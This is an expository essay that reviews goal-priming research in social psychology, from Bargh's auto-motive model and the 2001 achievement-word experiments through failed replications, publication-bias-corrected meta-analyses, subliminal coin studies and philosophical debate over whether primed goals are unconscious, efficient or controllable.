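John Bargh proposed the theory behind goal priming, the auto-motive model, in 1990. Psychologists already knew that people and objects can automatically bring ideas to mind, as when meeting a member of some group activates a stereotype. They usually explained this by saying that two mental representations become linked if they are often active at the same time. Bargh reasoned that goals are mental representations too, so a goal that someone often pursues in a certain setting should become linked to that setting. Gollwitzer and Bargh give the example of a person who always competed with their siblings. Eventually the mere presence of a sibling should activate the goal of competing, even if the person has not chosen to compete this time.

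The model's bolder claim is that a goal activated in this way works just like one the person has adopted deliberately. A driver who absent-mindedly takes the road to the office on a Sunday is repeating a familiar action out of habit, whereas someone with an active goal of competing should try to win even at a game they have never played, and keep trying when it gets difficult.

Most goal priming experiments use words that name the goal, such as "win". At best, they show that a goal can become active without a decision, not how the link between a setting and a goal forms. In 2003, Fitzsimons and Bargh came closer to testing the theory by reminding participants of their mothers and then measuring their verbal ability. The reminder improved the scores of people who usually try to make their mothers proud, but not of people who pursue other goals with their mothers, such as helping them. But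 the researchers relied on links that participants reported and did not create any.

### Two tasks that seem unrelated

Participants who suspect that a cue is meant to influence them may deliberately go along with it, so researchers present the cue and the measurement as separate studies. In the first, participants might unscramble sentences, some containing words related to a goal. In the second, they do a task that the goal could affect.

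Chartrand and Bargh used this design in 1996. Some participants unscrambled sentences with words about forming an impression of someone, such as "judge" and "evaluate", and others saw words about memorising, such as "retain" and "absorb". All then read descriptions of 16 things a person had done, expecting to answer questions about them. In a surprise memory test, those who had seen the impression words remembered more of the descriptions and organised them better by theme.

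Earlier researchers had found the same pattern when they openly told people to form an impression or to memorise. It makes it less likely that participants were just trying to please the experimenter, since few people would guess that words about memorising should lead to worse memory. Afterwards, very few participants said they had been trying to form an impression or to memorise.

### Achievement words

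The best-known goal priming experiments are in a 2001 paper by Bargh, Gollwitzer and three colleagues. In Experiment 1, 78 people began with a word-search puzzle. For some, the hidden words included "win", "compete" and "succeed", and for the others they were neutral words such as "carpet" and "river". Those who had looked for the achievement words found more words in later puzzles than the others did.

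In *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects*, Harris, Coburn and colleagues (2013) estimated that the difference was about 0.70 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, the average person in the achievement group does better than about 76 percent of the neutral group.

The words might have improved performance without activating a goal, by making the idea of achievement more accessible, just as reading "doctor" makes people quicker to recognise "nurse". Experiment 3 added a delay to distinguish this explanation from goal pursuit. An idea that has just come to mind normally fades within minutes, whereas theories of motivation predict that a goal stays active, or becomes stronger, until the person reaches it or gives it up.

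After the first puzzle, participants either went straight on to the next task or first spent five minutes drawing their family tree. Some then judged a somewhat ambitious character in a story, and others did another word puzzle. Without the delay, people who had seen the achievement words judged the character as more ambitious and found more words in the puzzle. After five minutes, the effect on judgement had disappeared, while the effect on performance had more than doubled. Gollwitzer and Bargh conclude that the words had activated both an idea and a goal, and that only the idea had faded.

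Experiment 5 tested whether people would return to an interrupted task. A staged power cut stopped participants halfway through a word search. When the power came back five minutes later, the experimenter said they had time either to finish the word search or to rate how funny some cartoons were, but not both. Other people had greatly preferred the cartoons to the word search. Of the participants who had seen achievement words, 66 percent went back to the word search, compared with 35 percent of the rest. Two other experiments in the paper concerned cooperation and persistence after a signal to stop.

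If these results are sound, they are hard to explain without a goal. If priming only made an idea more accessible, the effect should not grow over five minutes, and people would have no obvious reason to choose a dull puzzle over cartoons.

### How a word could lead to effort

Accounts of deliberate goal pursuit usually assume that people consider whether a goal is feasible and worthwhile before committing to it. Goal priming would have to work without that step. Custers and Aarts (2010) propose in *The Unconscious Will* that two simpler processes replace it.

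In one process, thinking of a result, such as a cup in the hand, prepares the movements that produce it, because people have learned from experience which movements lead to which results. William James described this as the ideomotor principle. The other process supplies effort. If the idea of the result comes with a positive feeling, the feeling signals that the result is worth working for. The feeling may come from past experience or from something pleasant that happens as the person thinks of the result. Neither process requires the person to be aware of having a goal.

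A 2008 study by Aarts, Custers and Marien tried to separate the two processes. Young adults saw words about physical exertion too briefly to read them, sometimes together with visible positive words such as "good" and "nice". They then squeezed a handgrip when told to. The exertion words made people start squeezing sooner, but people squeezed harder and for longer only if those words had appeared with positive words. The theory predicts this difference between preparation and effort.

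In a 2007 study, Custers and Aarts briefly flashed words about socialising, a goal many students already value, then gave participants a mouse-skills test. If enough time was left after the test, participants could enter a lottery for tickets to a student party. Those exposed to the words worked faster, especially if they had strong positive associations with socialising. Their self-reported motivation did not account for the effect. Because people have no existing habit of clicking a mouse quickly to get to a party, the result suggests that an unseen word can make people use a new means to a goal.

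Custers and Aarts also rely on *How the Brain Translates Money into Force* (Pessiglione and colleagues, 2007), in which 18 people squeezed a handgrip in a brain scanner. Before each squeeze, a picture of either a one-pound or a one-penny coin appeared between two masks, for 17, 50 or 100 milliseconds. The harder people squeezed, the more of that amount they could keep. They squeezed harder for pounds than for pennies at all three durations, even though they almost never reported seeing a coin at the two shorter ones. The difference remained when the researchers considered only the conditions in which people's guesses about the coin were no better than chance.

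The brain recordings partly supported this. The ventral pallidum, a region deep in the front of the brain, responded more to pounds at 50 and 100 milliseconds, but showed no reliable difference at 17 milliseconds.

This experiment is evidence for unconscious processing of a reward, but not for an unconscious goal. Participants knew they were squeezing to earn money, and were unaware only of how much was at stake. The unseen coin changed how hard they worked towards a goal they had consciously adopted.

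### Walking speed and word searches

The first famous failure to replicate a priming experiment involved a stereotype, not a goal. In 1996, Bargh, Chen and Burrows reported that students who unscrambled sentences containing words associated with old age walked away more slowly afterwards. Doyen and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2012 with more participants and automatic timing. According to their summary, reproduced in PSU Psychology's teaching materials *Priming effect*, the words had no effect in the first experiment. In a second experiment, they found slower walking only when they had led the experimenters to expect it.

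This failure was less surprising than it seemed. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026), a blog post, counts 15 tests in eight articles available by 2012. Researchers who combined those tests would have expected the next study to find anything from a very large effect to a slight reversal. Several of the tests had not reproduced the original result, but the articles presented them as discoveries about when the effect occurs.

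The achievement experiments are closer to the claim about goals, and Harris and colleagues repeated two of them. The original puzzles no longer existed, so the team made new ones from the published description. Each participant drew a sealed puzzle from a box and completed it alone, to keep the experimenters from influencing anyone. The team also used five versions of each puzzle, because Bargh's group had apparently used only one with achievement words and one with neutral words. If those two differed in some other way, such as how many words ran diagonally, one might have been better practice for the puzzles that followed.

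Participants then had ten minutes to find 30 words:

| Experiment | Participants | Words found after achievement words | Words found after neutral words | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 98 | 17.8 | 19.4 | −0.24 |
| Five-minute delay | 66 | 19.3 | 19.3 | −0.03 |

Neither experiment showed any sign of a benefit. If the true effect were 0.70, the first would have had a 93 percent chance of detecting it and the second an 80 percent chance. Bargh suggested that the experimenter's absence from the room might have mattered. Harris and colleagues replied that other researchers had reported goal priming over the internet, with no experimenter present.

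A small effect is harder to exclude. If the true effect were 0.20, each experiment would have had less than a 20 percent chance of detecting it. The first experiment's 95 percent confidence interval ran from −0.64 to 0.15, which counts against effects much larger than 0.15. The second experiment is compatible with effects of up to 0.45. The original result is also much less convincing when combined with the first replication, because the average effect is then 0.16, with an interval from −0.14 to 0.46.

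FORRT's *The automated will*, a page in an online atlas of replications, lists the work of Harris and colleagues as the only replication of the 2001 paper. They tested whether achievement words improve performance, immediately and after a delay, but not whether people return to an interrupted task. The 66 percent result has therefore not been retested, but there is now less reason to expect it to hold because it depends on the same kind of achievement words.

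### Seventy attempts to repeat social priming

One failed replication may be due to chance or poor execution, so it helps to examine many. Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, collected 70 close replication attempts, nearly all published by 2019. Social priming is broader than goal priming and includes any claim that an incidental cue changes people's attitudes, judgements or behaviour.

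Everything depended on who did the repeating:

| Who repeated the experiment | Attempts | Significant effect in the original direction | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams with at least one original author | 18 | 12 | 0.40 |
| Independent teams | 52 | 0 | 0.002 |

The confidence interval for the independent teams ran only from −0.03 to 0.03. If all 52 effects they looked for were zero, about one attempt should still have succeeded by chance, and there would be roughly a one in four chance that none did. The results are therefore what we would expect if none of the effects existed.

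Defenders of priming argue that the effects depend on subtle features of the situation that the original researchers know how to arrange, which could explain why their own replications succeed. But the independent teams included more than 160 researchers, and it is unlikely that they all missed the right conditions. Their results varied no more than chance would produce, whereas an effect that depends on the situation should have appeared in some laboratories and not in others. The original researchers may also have had more freedom to choose which results to report. Only one of the 27 replications with plans registered in advance succeeded.

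The 70 attempts are not a random sample of priming research, because researchers tend to repeat findings that are famous, surprising or already in doubt. Many of the attempts concerned stereotypes or money. The review is strong evidence against the typical social priming effect, but it does not show that every goal priming effect is zero.

### Hundreds of studies with positive results

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, seem to show the opposite. Weingarten, Chen and colleagues (2016) combined 352 effects from 133 studies in which people incidentally read words related to an action or a goal. The average effect on behaviour was between 0.33 and 0.35 standard deviations, depending on the statistical model, and it was larger when people valued the goal. Weingarten and colleagues judged that selective publication had inflated the average effect only slightly.

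An effect of 0.35 would be modest but useful, since the average primed person would do better than about 64 percent of unprimed people. However, an experiment would need about 260 participants to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Bargh's Experiment 1, with 78 participants, would have had about a one in three chance.

Small experiments can also make an effect look larger than it is if researchers mainly publish the ones that find an effect. The original studies in Mac Giolla and colleagues' review averaged 63 participants. With 63 people in two groups, a difference has to reach about 0.5 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If only significant results in the expected direction are published, the average published effect will exceed 0.5 even if the true effect is zero. The original studies' average effect was 0.72 standard deviations.

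Dai, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Priming Behavior*, assembled a larger collection, with 862 effects from 351 studies. Besides words about actions and goals, it included cues such as money, God and national flags. The average effect was 0.37. They then estimated what the average would be after correcting for selective publication, using several methods with different assumptions. The right-hand column covers only cues closely connected to an action or goal:

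| Correction | All cues | Action and goal cues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Severe selection for significant results in either direction | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Estimate for an extremely large study | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Significant results 10,000 times as likely to be published | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Severe selection for significant results in the expected direction only | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The estimate in the third row adjusts for the tendency of small studies in this collection to report larger effects. Researchers plot each study's effect against its imprecision, fit a line, and read off the effect where imprecision would be zero. For action and goal cues, this estimate was 0.10, which was not significantly different from zero. A variant of the method gave an estimate of 0.29 for all the cues together.

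The choice between the second row and the last matters most. Dai and colleagues prefer to assume selection in either direction because the published effects range from negative to positive. That is not a strong reason, because small studies produce some negative results by chance, and these don't show that researchers were as eager to publish a significant reversal as a significant success. But journals sometimes published studies of elderly priming that failed to show the expected effect, so assuming selection in one direction alone is probably too severe, and the truth may lie between the two assumptions.

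Dai and colleagues conclude that priming is real and robust, noting that the effect remained significant under most of their corrections, including one that allowed for extreme selection. Replication Index's *Priming* (2026) rejects this conclusion, arguing that combining unreliable studies does not make them reliable. Researchers can measure several outcomes, or analyse the data in several ways, and report only the results that show an effect. Dai and colleagues did not find larger effects in studies that excluded participants or adjusted for other variables, but they acknowledge that they could not detect unreported practices.

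Studies registered in advance leave less room for such choices, and their average effect was 0.02. This average came from only 13 effects and had a confidence interval from −0.20 to 0.24, so Dai and colleagues consider it barely informative. They add that most of these studies were replications, which may be easier to publish when they fail. The result is weak on its own, but it agrees with the much larger set of independent replications, whose results could not be explained by a few unpublished successes.

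In the meta-analysis, the effect reversed to −0.45 when researchers made the primed action or goal less valuable to participants, compared with 0.38 when they left its value alone. For cues such as money or flags, lowering the value made no significant difference. We would expect this pattern if action words activate goals, because people do not pursue what they don't want. However, Custers and Aarts's mechanism would also seem to predict a stronger effect when the value is raised, and the meta-analysis did not find one. Nearly nine in ten of the studies did not manipulate value, so the evidence for the reversal comes from a small share of them. If selective reporting produced much of the average effect, it could also have produced this pattern.

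### Primed goals at work and at school

Some organisational psychologists have tried to apply goal priming in practice. Replication Index's *Gary Latham* (2026) describes how Latham, a prominent researcher on deliberate goal setting, came to draw on Bargh's model. In one line of studies, Latham and colleagues gave call-centre employees a photograph of a woman winning a race and measured how much money they raised.

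The published results look impressive. *An updated meta-analysis of the primed goal-organizational behaviour relationship* reports an average effect of 0.44 across 43 effects, and 0.42 for performance alone. The three new studies it added barely changed an earlier estimate of 0.45. All three were laboratory experiments that measured the outcome within minutes, so they provide little evidence about whether a photograph can keep employees working harder through a shift.

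Dai and colleagues say that the earlier meta-analysis, by Chen and colleagues, did not assess publication bias. *Publication bias and low power in field studies on goal priming* (2021) argues that this bias and small samples undermine the workplace evidence in particular. An average of 0.44 from such studies may therefore be compatible with a true effect near zero, as in the wider literature.

Results outside the workplace are mixed. In *Can Achievement Goals be Primed in Competitive Tasks?* (Greenlees, Figgins and Kearney, 2014), 66 footballers took 20 penalties before and after a priming task, which had no significant effect on performance. The players were divided among five conditions, so the study could have detected only a large effect. In *Schoolbook Texts* (2016), by contrast, achievement-related passages from schoolbooks improved performance on arithmetic and anagrams in two large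 samples. The effects were small, and in the anagram experiment their direction varied by condition. These experiments are consistent with a small effect of achievement words, but not with the large one found with the original puzzles.

### Later tests of rewards and effort

The finding that unseen rewards affect effort has held up better. Hinze, Uslu and colleagues (2021) adapted the pound-and-penny experiment to eye movements in *The effect of subliminal incentives on goal-directed eye movements*. In each round, the 38 participants had eight seconds to move their eyes back and forth between the centre of a screen and as many as 18 targets. A masked picture of a 50-cent or 1-cent coin indicated how much they could earn.

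People moved their eyes more often for the larger coin, even when it appeared too briefly for them to identify. The effect was stronger when they could see the coin. Hinze and colleagues repeated the experiment with 16 more people, also lowering the coins' contrast to make sure nobody could see them. The unseen coins again affected how often people moved their eyes, but affected the speed of the movements less reliably. Hinze and colleagues also cite several other studies in which unseen rewards increased physical or mental effort, although some researchers found that such rewards do little to improve people's strategy in complex tasks.

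These studies have small samples and extend Pessiglione's experiment rather than repeating it exactly. Still, the effect has now appeared with different movements and in different laboratories, unlike the effect of the achievement words. Each participant also completes many trials with both coins, so researchers can compare each person's results for the two coins. In a typical achievement experiment, each person contributes a single score, so differences in ability between people can hide a small effect.

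In the coin experiments, people already know that a pound is worth more than a penny. Other researchers have tested whether people can learn which unseen symbols lead to rewards. FORRT's *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain* records that Skora and colleagues attempted a registered replication of one such study in 2023 and found evidence that no unconscious learning took place. This makes it less likely that unseen events can give a new goal its value, though it doesn't count against the coin result.

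The evidence for unseen words about exertion is less secure. Takarada and Nozaki closely followed the 2008 handgrip study in *Motivational goal-priming with or without awareness produces faster and stronger force exertion* (2018), testing 18 people who could see the exertion words and 18 who could not. Both groups started squeezing sooner and exerted more total force after exertion words than after random letters, with no reliable difference between the groups.

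However, everyone did the condition with random letters first, so people may have improved through practice. An earlier experiment, *Maximal Voluntary Force Strengthened by the Enhancement of Motor System State* (2014), avoided this problem by assigning each of 60 people to only one of three conditions. Takarada and Nozaki describe a 7 percent gain in maximum grip force in that experiment. It had only 20 people per condition, so it needs an independent replication before it can count as strong evidence.

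*The nonconscious cessation of affiliative motivation* (Engeser, Hagemeyer and Aarts, 2018), a larger follow-up to the party lottery experiment, tested a related finding rather than the basic effect. The finding was that unseen words about socialising no longer make people work faster if unpleasant words accompany them. The 191 students took 26.0 seconds to finish a mouse task when neutral words accompanied the socialising words and 26.8 seconds when unpleasant ones did. The difference was in the predicted direction but not statistically reliable. It was larger among students who said they greatly enjoyed company, which fits the idea that a cue works only if the goal already matters to the person.

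Every student in this experiment was shown words about socialising. Engeser and colleagues did not include a control group without these words, because they wanted more participants for the comparison between neutral and unpleasant words. Their experiment therefore can't establish whether the unseen words about socialising made anyone work harder for a party ticket.

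## Which features nonconscious goal pursuit has

Goal priming involves at least two processes. A cue such as the word "win" activates a goal, and the active goal then guides what the person does, perhaps for several minutes. These processes can differ in which features of automaticity they have. Similarly, a remark at breakfast can start someone worrying in an instant, and the worrying can then occupy them all morning.

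Many goal priming experiments have not replicated well, so part of this profile holds only if the effects they reported are real.

### What its proponents mean by "automatic"

The most modest claim is that nonconscious goal pursuit has one feature of automaticity, lack of awareness. Papies and Aarts, in *Automatic self-regulation*, call goal pursuit automatic if people are unaware of what triggers it and of the processes that guide their behaviour. They accept that other features of automaticity may apply, but set them aside. Sheeran, Gollwitzer and Bargh (2012) likewise define nonconscious processes as mental operations that the person is unaware of.

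In their earlier chapter, Gollwitzer and Bargh claim much more. They write that unconscious motivations respond to circumstances "immediately and effortlessly", and that this efficiency makes them especially useful in busy social settings, where people have little attention to spare. They call such motivation unconscious because external stimuli trigger and guide it, rather than conscious choice and control. That is a reason to call it unintentional and uncontrolled, but it doesn't show that people are unaware of the goal. Someone who starts competing with their sister without choosing to can still notice that they are doing it.

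Custers and Aarts agree that people can be unaware of a goal, but conclude that the control of unconscious goals is "flexible and effortful". This is partly compatible with the chapter by Gollwitzer and Bargh, because a cue might activate a goal without effort even if pursuing it takes a lot of effort. But Gollwitzer and Bargh also say that unconscious goals keep people on task while their conscious attention is on something else. This claim is about pursuing a goal, so it is hard to reconcile with "effortful".

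### Did the primed participants know they were cooperating?

Gollwitzer and Bargh consider Experiment 2 of the 2001 paper their strongest evidence that people are unaware of a primed goal while they pursue it. Participants could cooperate or compete with an opponent in a negotiation. Some had first read words about cooperation. Separately, the experimenter told some participants to cooperate. The words and the instruction each increased cooperation.

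Afterwards, everyone rated how hard they had tried to cooperate. Among participants who had received the instruction, those who said they had tried harder had made more cooperative moves. Among participants who had only read the words, the correlation between ratings and cooperative moves was close to zero.

Simple forgetting doesn't explain the difference, because both groups gave their ratings at the same point and the instructed group's ratings were fairly accurate. But the instruction may have helped people remember, since it gave them a reason to keep track of whether they were cooperating. People without the instruction may have thought "I don't want to look greedy" or "let's get this over with", and made generous offers without classing them as cooperation. They would then have had a conscious goal that led to cooperative behaviour, but the rating scale measured a different goal, a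 mistake Newell and Shanks warn about.

A comparison with people who received neither the words nor the instruction would help. If their ratings also failed to match their behaviour, the mismatch would result from having no instruction and would not be evidence of anything special about primed goals.

The correlations are also imprecise unless the groups are large. In a group of 20 people, for example, an observed correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.44 and 0.44. Even if the observed correlation were 0.5 in one group of 20 and zero in another, the difference would not be statistically reliable.

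Custers, Vermeent and Aarts (2019), who are proponents of nonconscious goal pursuit, concede in *Does Goal Pursuit Require Conscious Awareness?* that participants may have forgotten what happened earlier in the study, or may not want to admit that something influenced them. They add that the evidence for unawareness usually consists of failing to find a relationship, and a small study can easily miss a relationship that exists.

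There is better evidence that people are unaware of the cue's influence. Fitzsimons and Bargh asked travellers waiting at an airport about either a friend or a co-worker, then measured whether they would volunteer to help the experimenter. When the researchers explained that the questions had affected this decision, most of the travellers did not believe them. But the travellers knew they were agreeing to help, and were unaware only of a cause of their decision, which is much more ordinary than being unaware of the goal itself.

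### A conscious desire with an unnoticed cause

The philosopher Christoph Lumer (2019) argues in *Unconscious Motives and Actions* that most goal priming works in this more ordinary way. He acknowledges that many of the experiments have failed to replicate, but he thinks it unlikely that every priming effect is an artefact, and he asks what the real ones would involve.

Lumer suggests several explanations for why people who have found "succeed" and "master" in one puzzle would find more words in the next, if they really do. The words might put people in an energetic mood, so that effective ways of searching come to mind first. In that case, people may have no goal of achieving anything beyond finishing the puzzle. The words might also prompt a general desire to achieve, which has the same effect on how people search. Or, when the next puzzle turns out to be hard work, the words might prompt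 a conscious goal of doing well. In all three explanations, people decide consciously how to approach the puzzle but don't notice that the earlier words affected the decision.

A cue can influence a choice unnoticed because people rarely calculate which option is best. They recall a few considerations and make an overall judgement, and they are more likely to recall and give weight to whatever has recently been on their mind. Lumer expects the influence to go unnoticed mainly when the options are about equally good, as they are in most priming experiments. If a cue pushed people towards a clearly worse option, they would probably notice and correct for it.

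The staged power cut experiment fits this last point badly, since primed participants tended to choose the dull word search over the cartoons. Lumer could reply that the word search was no longer clearly worse for someone who now wanted to finish what they had started. This is reasonable, but it makes the objection harder to test, because almost any choice looks acceptable if we assume a suitable desire.

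Custers and Aarts accept that people who can read a cue might form a conscious intention in response. They therefore cite experiments with subliminal cues, which people cannot decide to follow because they do not see them. In these experiments, people worked harder on a task after subliminal words about achievement, and drank more in a taste test after subliminal words about drinking.

Lumer extends the objection to subliminal cues because an unseen word could still lead to a conscious desire. A student exposed to a flash of "party" may find a moment later that going out tonight sounds appealing, without knowing why. Masking the word prevents people from being aware of it, but doesn't show whether they are aware of the resulting desire.

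In most of the subliminal experiments, researchers asked participants afterwards how motivated they had been. Participants who worked harder usually reported more motivation, but those exposed to the goal words did not report more than the others. Custers and Aarts conclude that the goal words do not work by making people consciously motivated. They think people may infer their motivation afterwards from how hard they worked.

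When a cue increases effort but not reported motivation, this counts against conscious motivation as the cause, provided that people report accurately how motivated they were at the time. Suppose that a cue increases effort by 0.35 standard deviations, roughly the average in Weingarten and colleagues' meta-analysis, and that reported motivation correlates at 0.4 with effort. If people infer their motivation from their effort, the cue should raise their reports by only 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.14 standard deviations, and a researcher would need about 1,600 participants to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that. If instead conscious motivation produces the whole effect, the cue must raise motivation by 0.35 / 0.4, or nearly 0.9 standard deviations, which a study with 50 participants would usually detect. If reports are inaccurate, this expected difference shrinks and the argument becomes much weaker.

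According to *The Addict in Us all*, however, Aarts and Custers found in an earlier experiment that subliminally pairing a goal with something pleasant made people say they wanted to pursue it more. In that case the procedure did produce a conscious desire, as Lumer would predict.

A field experiment with dieters has the same ambiguity. Researchers gave shoppers a flyer at the entrance to a grocery store, and some of the flyers contained words about dieting. The dieting flyer led overweight shoppers to buy fewer unhealthy snacks but did not affect shoppers of normal weight. Papies and Aarts report that it made no difference how much the shoppers thought about the flyer, and take this to mean that the effect did not require awareness. But a shopper could forget the flyer immediately and still be thinking about their weight when choosing snacks.

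### Why similarity to conscious pursuit is weak evidence

Gollwitzer and Bargh support their theory by listing ways in which primed goals resemble conscious ones. One example comes from Chartrand's experiments on success and failure, in which participants tried to solve anagrams that were either very easy or impossible. Among participants first primed with achievement, those given the easy anagrams were happier afterward and did better on a later test of verbal ability than those given the impossible ones. Among participants who had not been primed, the difficulty of the anagrams didn't affect mood or later scores. Gollwitzer and Bargh conclude that people's moods can depend on whether they succeed at a goal they don't know they have.

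These results are good evidence that a goal was active, since it is hard to see why success would please people who did not want to succeed. But we would also expect them if the primed participants consciously wanted to do well. The same is true of persistence and of returning to an interrupted task. Finding more similarities to conscious goal pursuit makes it more plausible that people have a goal, but doesn't help show that they are unaware of it.

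Custers and colleagues argue that if seen and unseen coins always have the same effect in experiments with masked coins, a critic can say that participants saw them all. A difference in effect is better evidence that some of the coins went unseen.

Zedelius, Veling and Aarts found one such difference in 2012. At the start of each trial, participants learned whether they would be able to earn the upcoming reward. A clearly visible high reward improved their performance only if they could earn it, but a high reward shown too briefly to see easily improved their performance even when they could not. The result is hard to explain by saying that they had seen the coin after all, because people who had consciously registered the amount would have had no reason to try harder for money they could not earn. As in the earlier coin experiments, however, the goal of earning money was conscious.

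### An unintended start and intended actions

A primed goal starts unintentionally under the three-ingredient definition. Participants who look for "compete" in a grid of letters are trying to solve a puzzle, not to make themselves more competitive. If they become more competitive anyway, it wasn't because they intended to.

People could bring about the same process on purpose. Gollwitzer and Bargh suggest that a photograph of someone close, on a desk or wall, can activate the goals a person usually pursues with them. Someone intends this effect if they put up a picture of their mother to make themselves work harder, but not if they put it up because they like it.

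People can adopt a goal without intending to and still be selective about which goals they adopt. In experiments on goal contagion, participants read about a person whose behaviour implied a goal, such as earning money. They then tended to pursue that goal themselves, especially if they needed money, but not if the person had pursued it in a socially unacceptable way. The participants' own values therefore seem to affect whether a goal becomes active, even when they don't decide to pursue it.

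The actions that follow, however, are intentional by any ordinary standard. In the word-search experiments, participants knew they were looking for words and meant to find them, because the experimenter had asked them to. In the power-cut experiment, they chose openly between two activities.

Lumer uses a common distinction from the philosophy of action to explain how an intentional action can serve a goal that the person did not intend to pursue. An action is intentional under a description if the person's intention represented it that way. A participant may search intentionally under the description "finding as many words as I can", but not under the description "living up to a standard of achievement". If achievement words brought that way of searching to mind, the behaviour will look to an observer like the result of a decision to achieve, although the participant never made such a decision.

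Some of the steps in between may be unintentional. Papies and Aarts describe experiments in which a reminder of a destination, such as a lecture, made people think of cycling, but only if they usually cycled there. The thought of cycling serves a goal without being intended, like the experienced driver's gear change. People presumably still unlock the bicycle and set off on purpose.

### Little effort to start, more to continue

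To show that nonconscious goal pursuit is efficient, researchers need to test it while people do a second task, and most goal priming research does not do this. When Gollwitzer and Bargh summarise what primed and conscious goals have in common, they list effects on mood, later striving, expectations about other people, and how long people persist. None of these effects shows how much attention pursuing the goal takes.

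In *Unconscious Goal Activation And The Hijacking Of The Executive Function*, Marien, Custers and colleagues (2012) reasoned that an unconsciously activated goal might take up executive control, the limited capacity that people use to hold information in mind, resist a habitual response or switch between tasks. If so, people should have less of it left for unrelated tasks.

This reverses the usual dual-task method, because the researcher adds the goal and tests whether people do worse on the demanding task. If people make, say, five errors on the task without the goal and eight with it, the goal has probably used some of the capacity the task requires. The researcher also needs an undemanding task for comparison, because if people did worse on that too, they might have lost interest.

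Marien and colleagues found that primed goals took up executive capacity that people needed for another task. If the result is sound, pursuing a primed goal is not efficient. It might use a person's attention even when they are unaware of the goal. Such a case would be useful in the debate about dual-process theories, because examples of processes that are both inefficient and outside awareness were hard to find.

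The result calls for caution because the researchers belong to the group that developed the theory, and the wider record of priming research makes independent replication especially important. Conscious distraction could also explain the result. Someone reminded of a party may start to daydream about it, which takes attention. To rule this out, researchers would have to check what people were thinking about during the task, not only whether they had noticed the cue.

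Experiments with masked coins support the idea that unconscious influences can increase effort. Custers and colleagues describe one from 2009 in which people memorised digits for a reward of either 50 cents or 1 cent. The researchers measured participants' pupils, which widen when people exert mental effort. Whether or not the coin was easy to see, the higher reward widened the pupils when there were five digits to remember but not when there were three. So people put in more effort when the task called for it, rather than just becoming more aroused at the prospect of money.

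In another experiment, participants saw a coin and then had to get 13 trials in a row right to earn it, which took about 41 seconds on average. They succeeded more often for higher rewards, again even when the coin was hard to see, and the researchers found no sign that the effect faded by the end. In these experiments, people put effort into a task they had consciously taken on. The experiments do not establish how much capacity it takes to register the coin's value, which may be very little.

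Marien (2014), in *Understanding and Motivating Human Control*, treats an increase in effort as a sign of a control process, because it suggests that the person has an obstacle to overcome. Although Marien's research aims to explain goal-directed behaviour without starting from conscious intentions, Marien writes that it is "still a matter of debate" whether conscious intentions bring about such effects.

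Much less is known about how much attention it takes to activate a primed goal. Activation seems to take little, since participants only solve a puzzle or watch a screen, though they do attend to the puzzle and often to the goal words themselves. To test whether activation is efficient, a researcher could have some participants remember a string of digits while they read the words, remove the load, and then measure the goal's effect. An effect as large as that in participants who had no digits to remember would support the claim that goals become active effortlessly.

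### Working on after the signal to stop

Experiment 4 of the 2001 paper seems at first to show that people cannot control a primed goal. Participants made words out of Scrabble tiles, some of them after being primed with achievement. The experimenter said she had to go to another room and would tell them over an intercom when to stop. A hidden camera recorded them. After the signal, more than 50 percent of the primed participants kept looking for words, compared with just over 20 percent of the others.

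Unlike participants in a stop-signal task, however, these people may not have been trying to stop when the voice on the intercom told them to. A person who wants a high score and believes that nobody is watching has a good reason to carry on. Gollwitzer and Bargh themselves describe the participants as secretly getting around an obstacle to a better result, which is how people behave when they know a rule and prefer to break it.

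The experiment therefore shows persistence. Like the knitting, the word search was uncontrolled but not necessarily uncontrollable. Researchers could test whether participants were able to stop by paying them to put down their pencils as soon as they hear the signal. If the primed participants then stopped as quickly as everyone else, that would show they could have stopped in the original experiment too.

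Stopping an action is also easier than getting rid of the goal behind it. The staged power cut forced participants to stop working, yet many of those who had seen achievement words went back to the puzzle five minutes later. Someone could likewise stop when asked and still want to finish. A complete test of control would therefore have to ask people to give up the goal itself and then measure whether it still affected them.

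There is some evidence that a primed goal ends once the person has satisfied it. Kawada and colleagues primed participants with a goal of competing, sometimes using subliminal words, and found that they then expected more competitive behaviour from a future partner. This effect disappeared if participants first had a chance to compete in a different task. Such an ending is not control, however, because the participants were not trying to end the goal.

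### Flexible pursuit

The word "control" can cause confusion here because it has two meanings. People can control a goal, for example by giving it up, and a goal can control behaviour by selecting and adjusting the actions that serve it. Custers and Aarts mostly mean the second when they write about the flexible control of unconscious goals. A goal could direct behaviour flexibly even if the person had no control over the goal.

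Flexibility distinguishes goals from habits. Custers and colleagues give the example of someone who always showers when the alarm clock rings. If the water turns permanently cold and the person keeps walking to the shower every morning, the alarm is triggering the action directly, and it is a habit. If they stop, they were pursuing the comfort of a warm shower.

In *Automatic and flexible*, Hassin, Bargh and Zimerman (2009) proposed that automatic goal pursuit can be as flexible as the deliberate kind. They tested this with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people sort cards by colour, shape or number. People have to work out which rule applies from whether the experimenter calls each choice right or wrong, and after a while the rule changes without warning. Inflexible people keep using the old rule. According to Custers and Aarts, participants primed with achievement sorted the cards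 more flexibly. A second study by Hassin and colleagues used a version of the Iowa Gambling Task, in which people learn from wins and losses which decks of cards are worth choosing.

A habit can't explain better card sorting, because the correct response keeps changing. But the participants were consciously trying to sort the cards correctly, and the achievement words may only have made them try harder or pay closer attention. In that case, the flexibility came from pursuing a conscious goal.

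Eitam, Hassin and Schul (2008), in *Nonconscious Goal Pursuit in Novel Environments*, tested the common view that an unconscious goal can only reproduce actions the person has already learned. In two experiments, they primed participants with achievement and then placed them in an unfamiliar environment with a hidden structure. The tasks measured implicit learning, in which people pick up regularities without trying to and often cannot describe them afterwards. The primed participants learned more in both experiments.

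This result is harder to explain by a clever strategy that came to mind, because implicit learning does not depend on choosing one. Lumer's broader suggestion still applies, since people in an energetic mood may attend more closely to the task and so learn more from it. Both sets of experiments also rely on priming an achievement goal, and the best-known results from this kind of priming have not been replicated in independent tests. Eitam and colleagues' experiments are evidence that nonconscious goal pursuit could extend beyond old habits, but they don't settle whether participants were unaware of wanting to do well.

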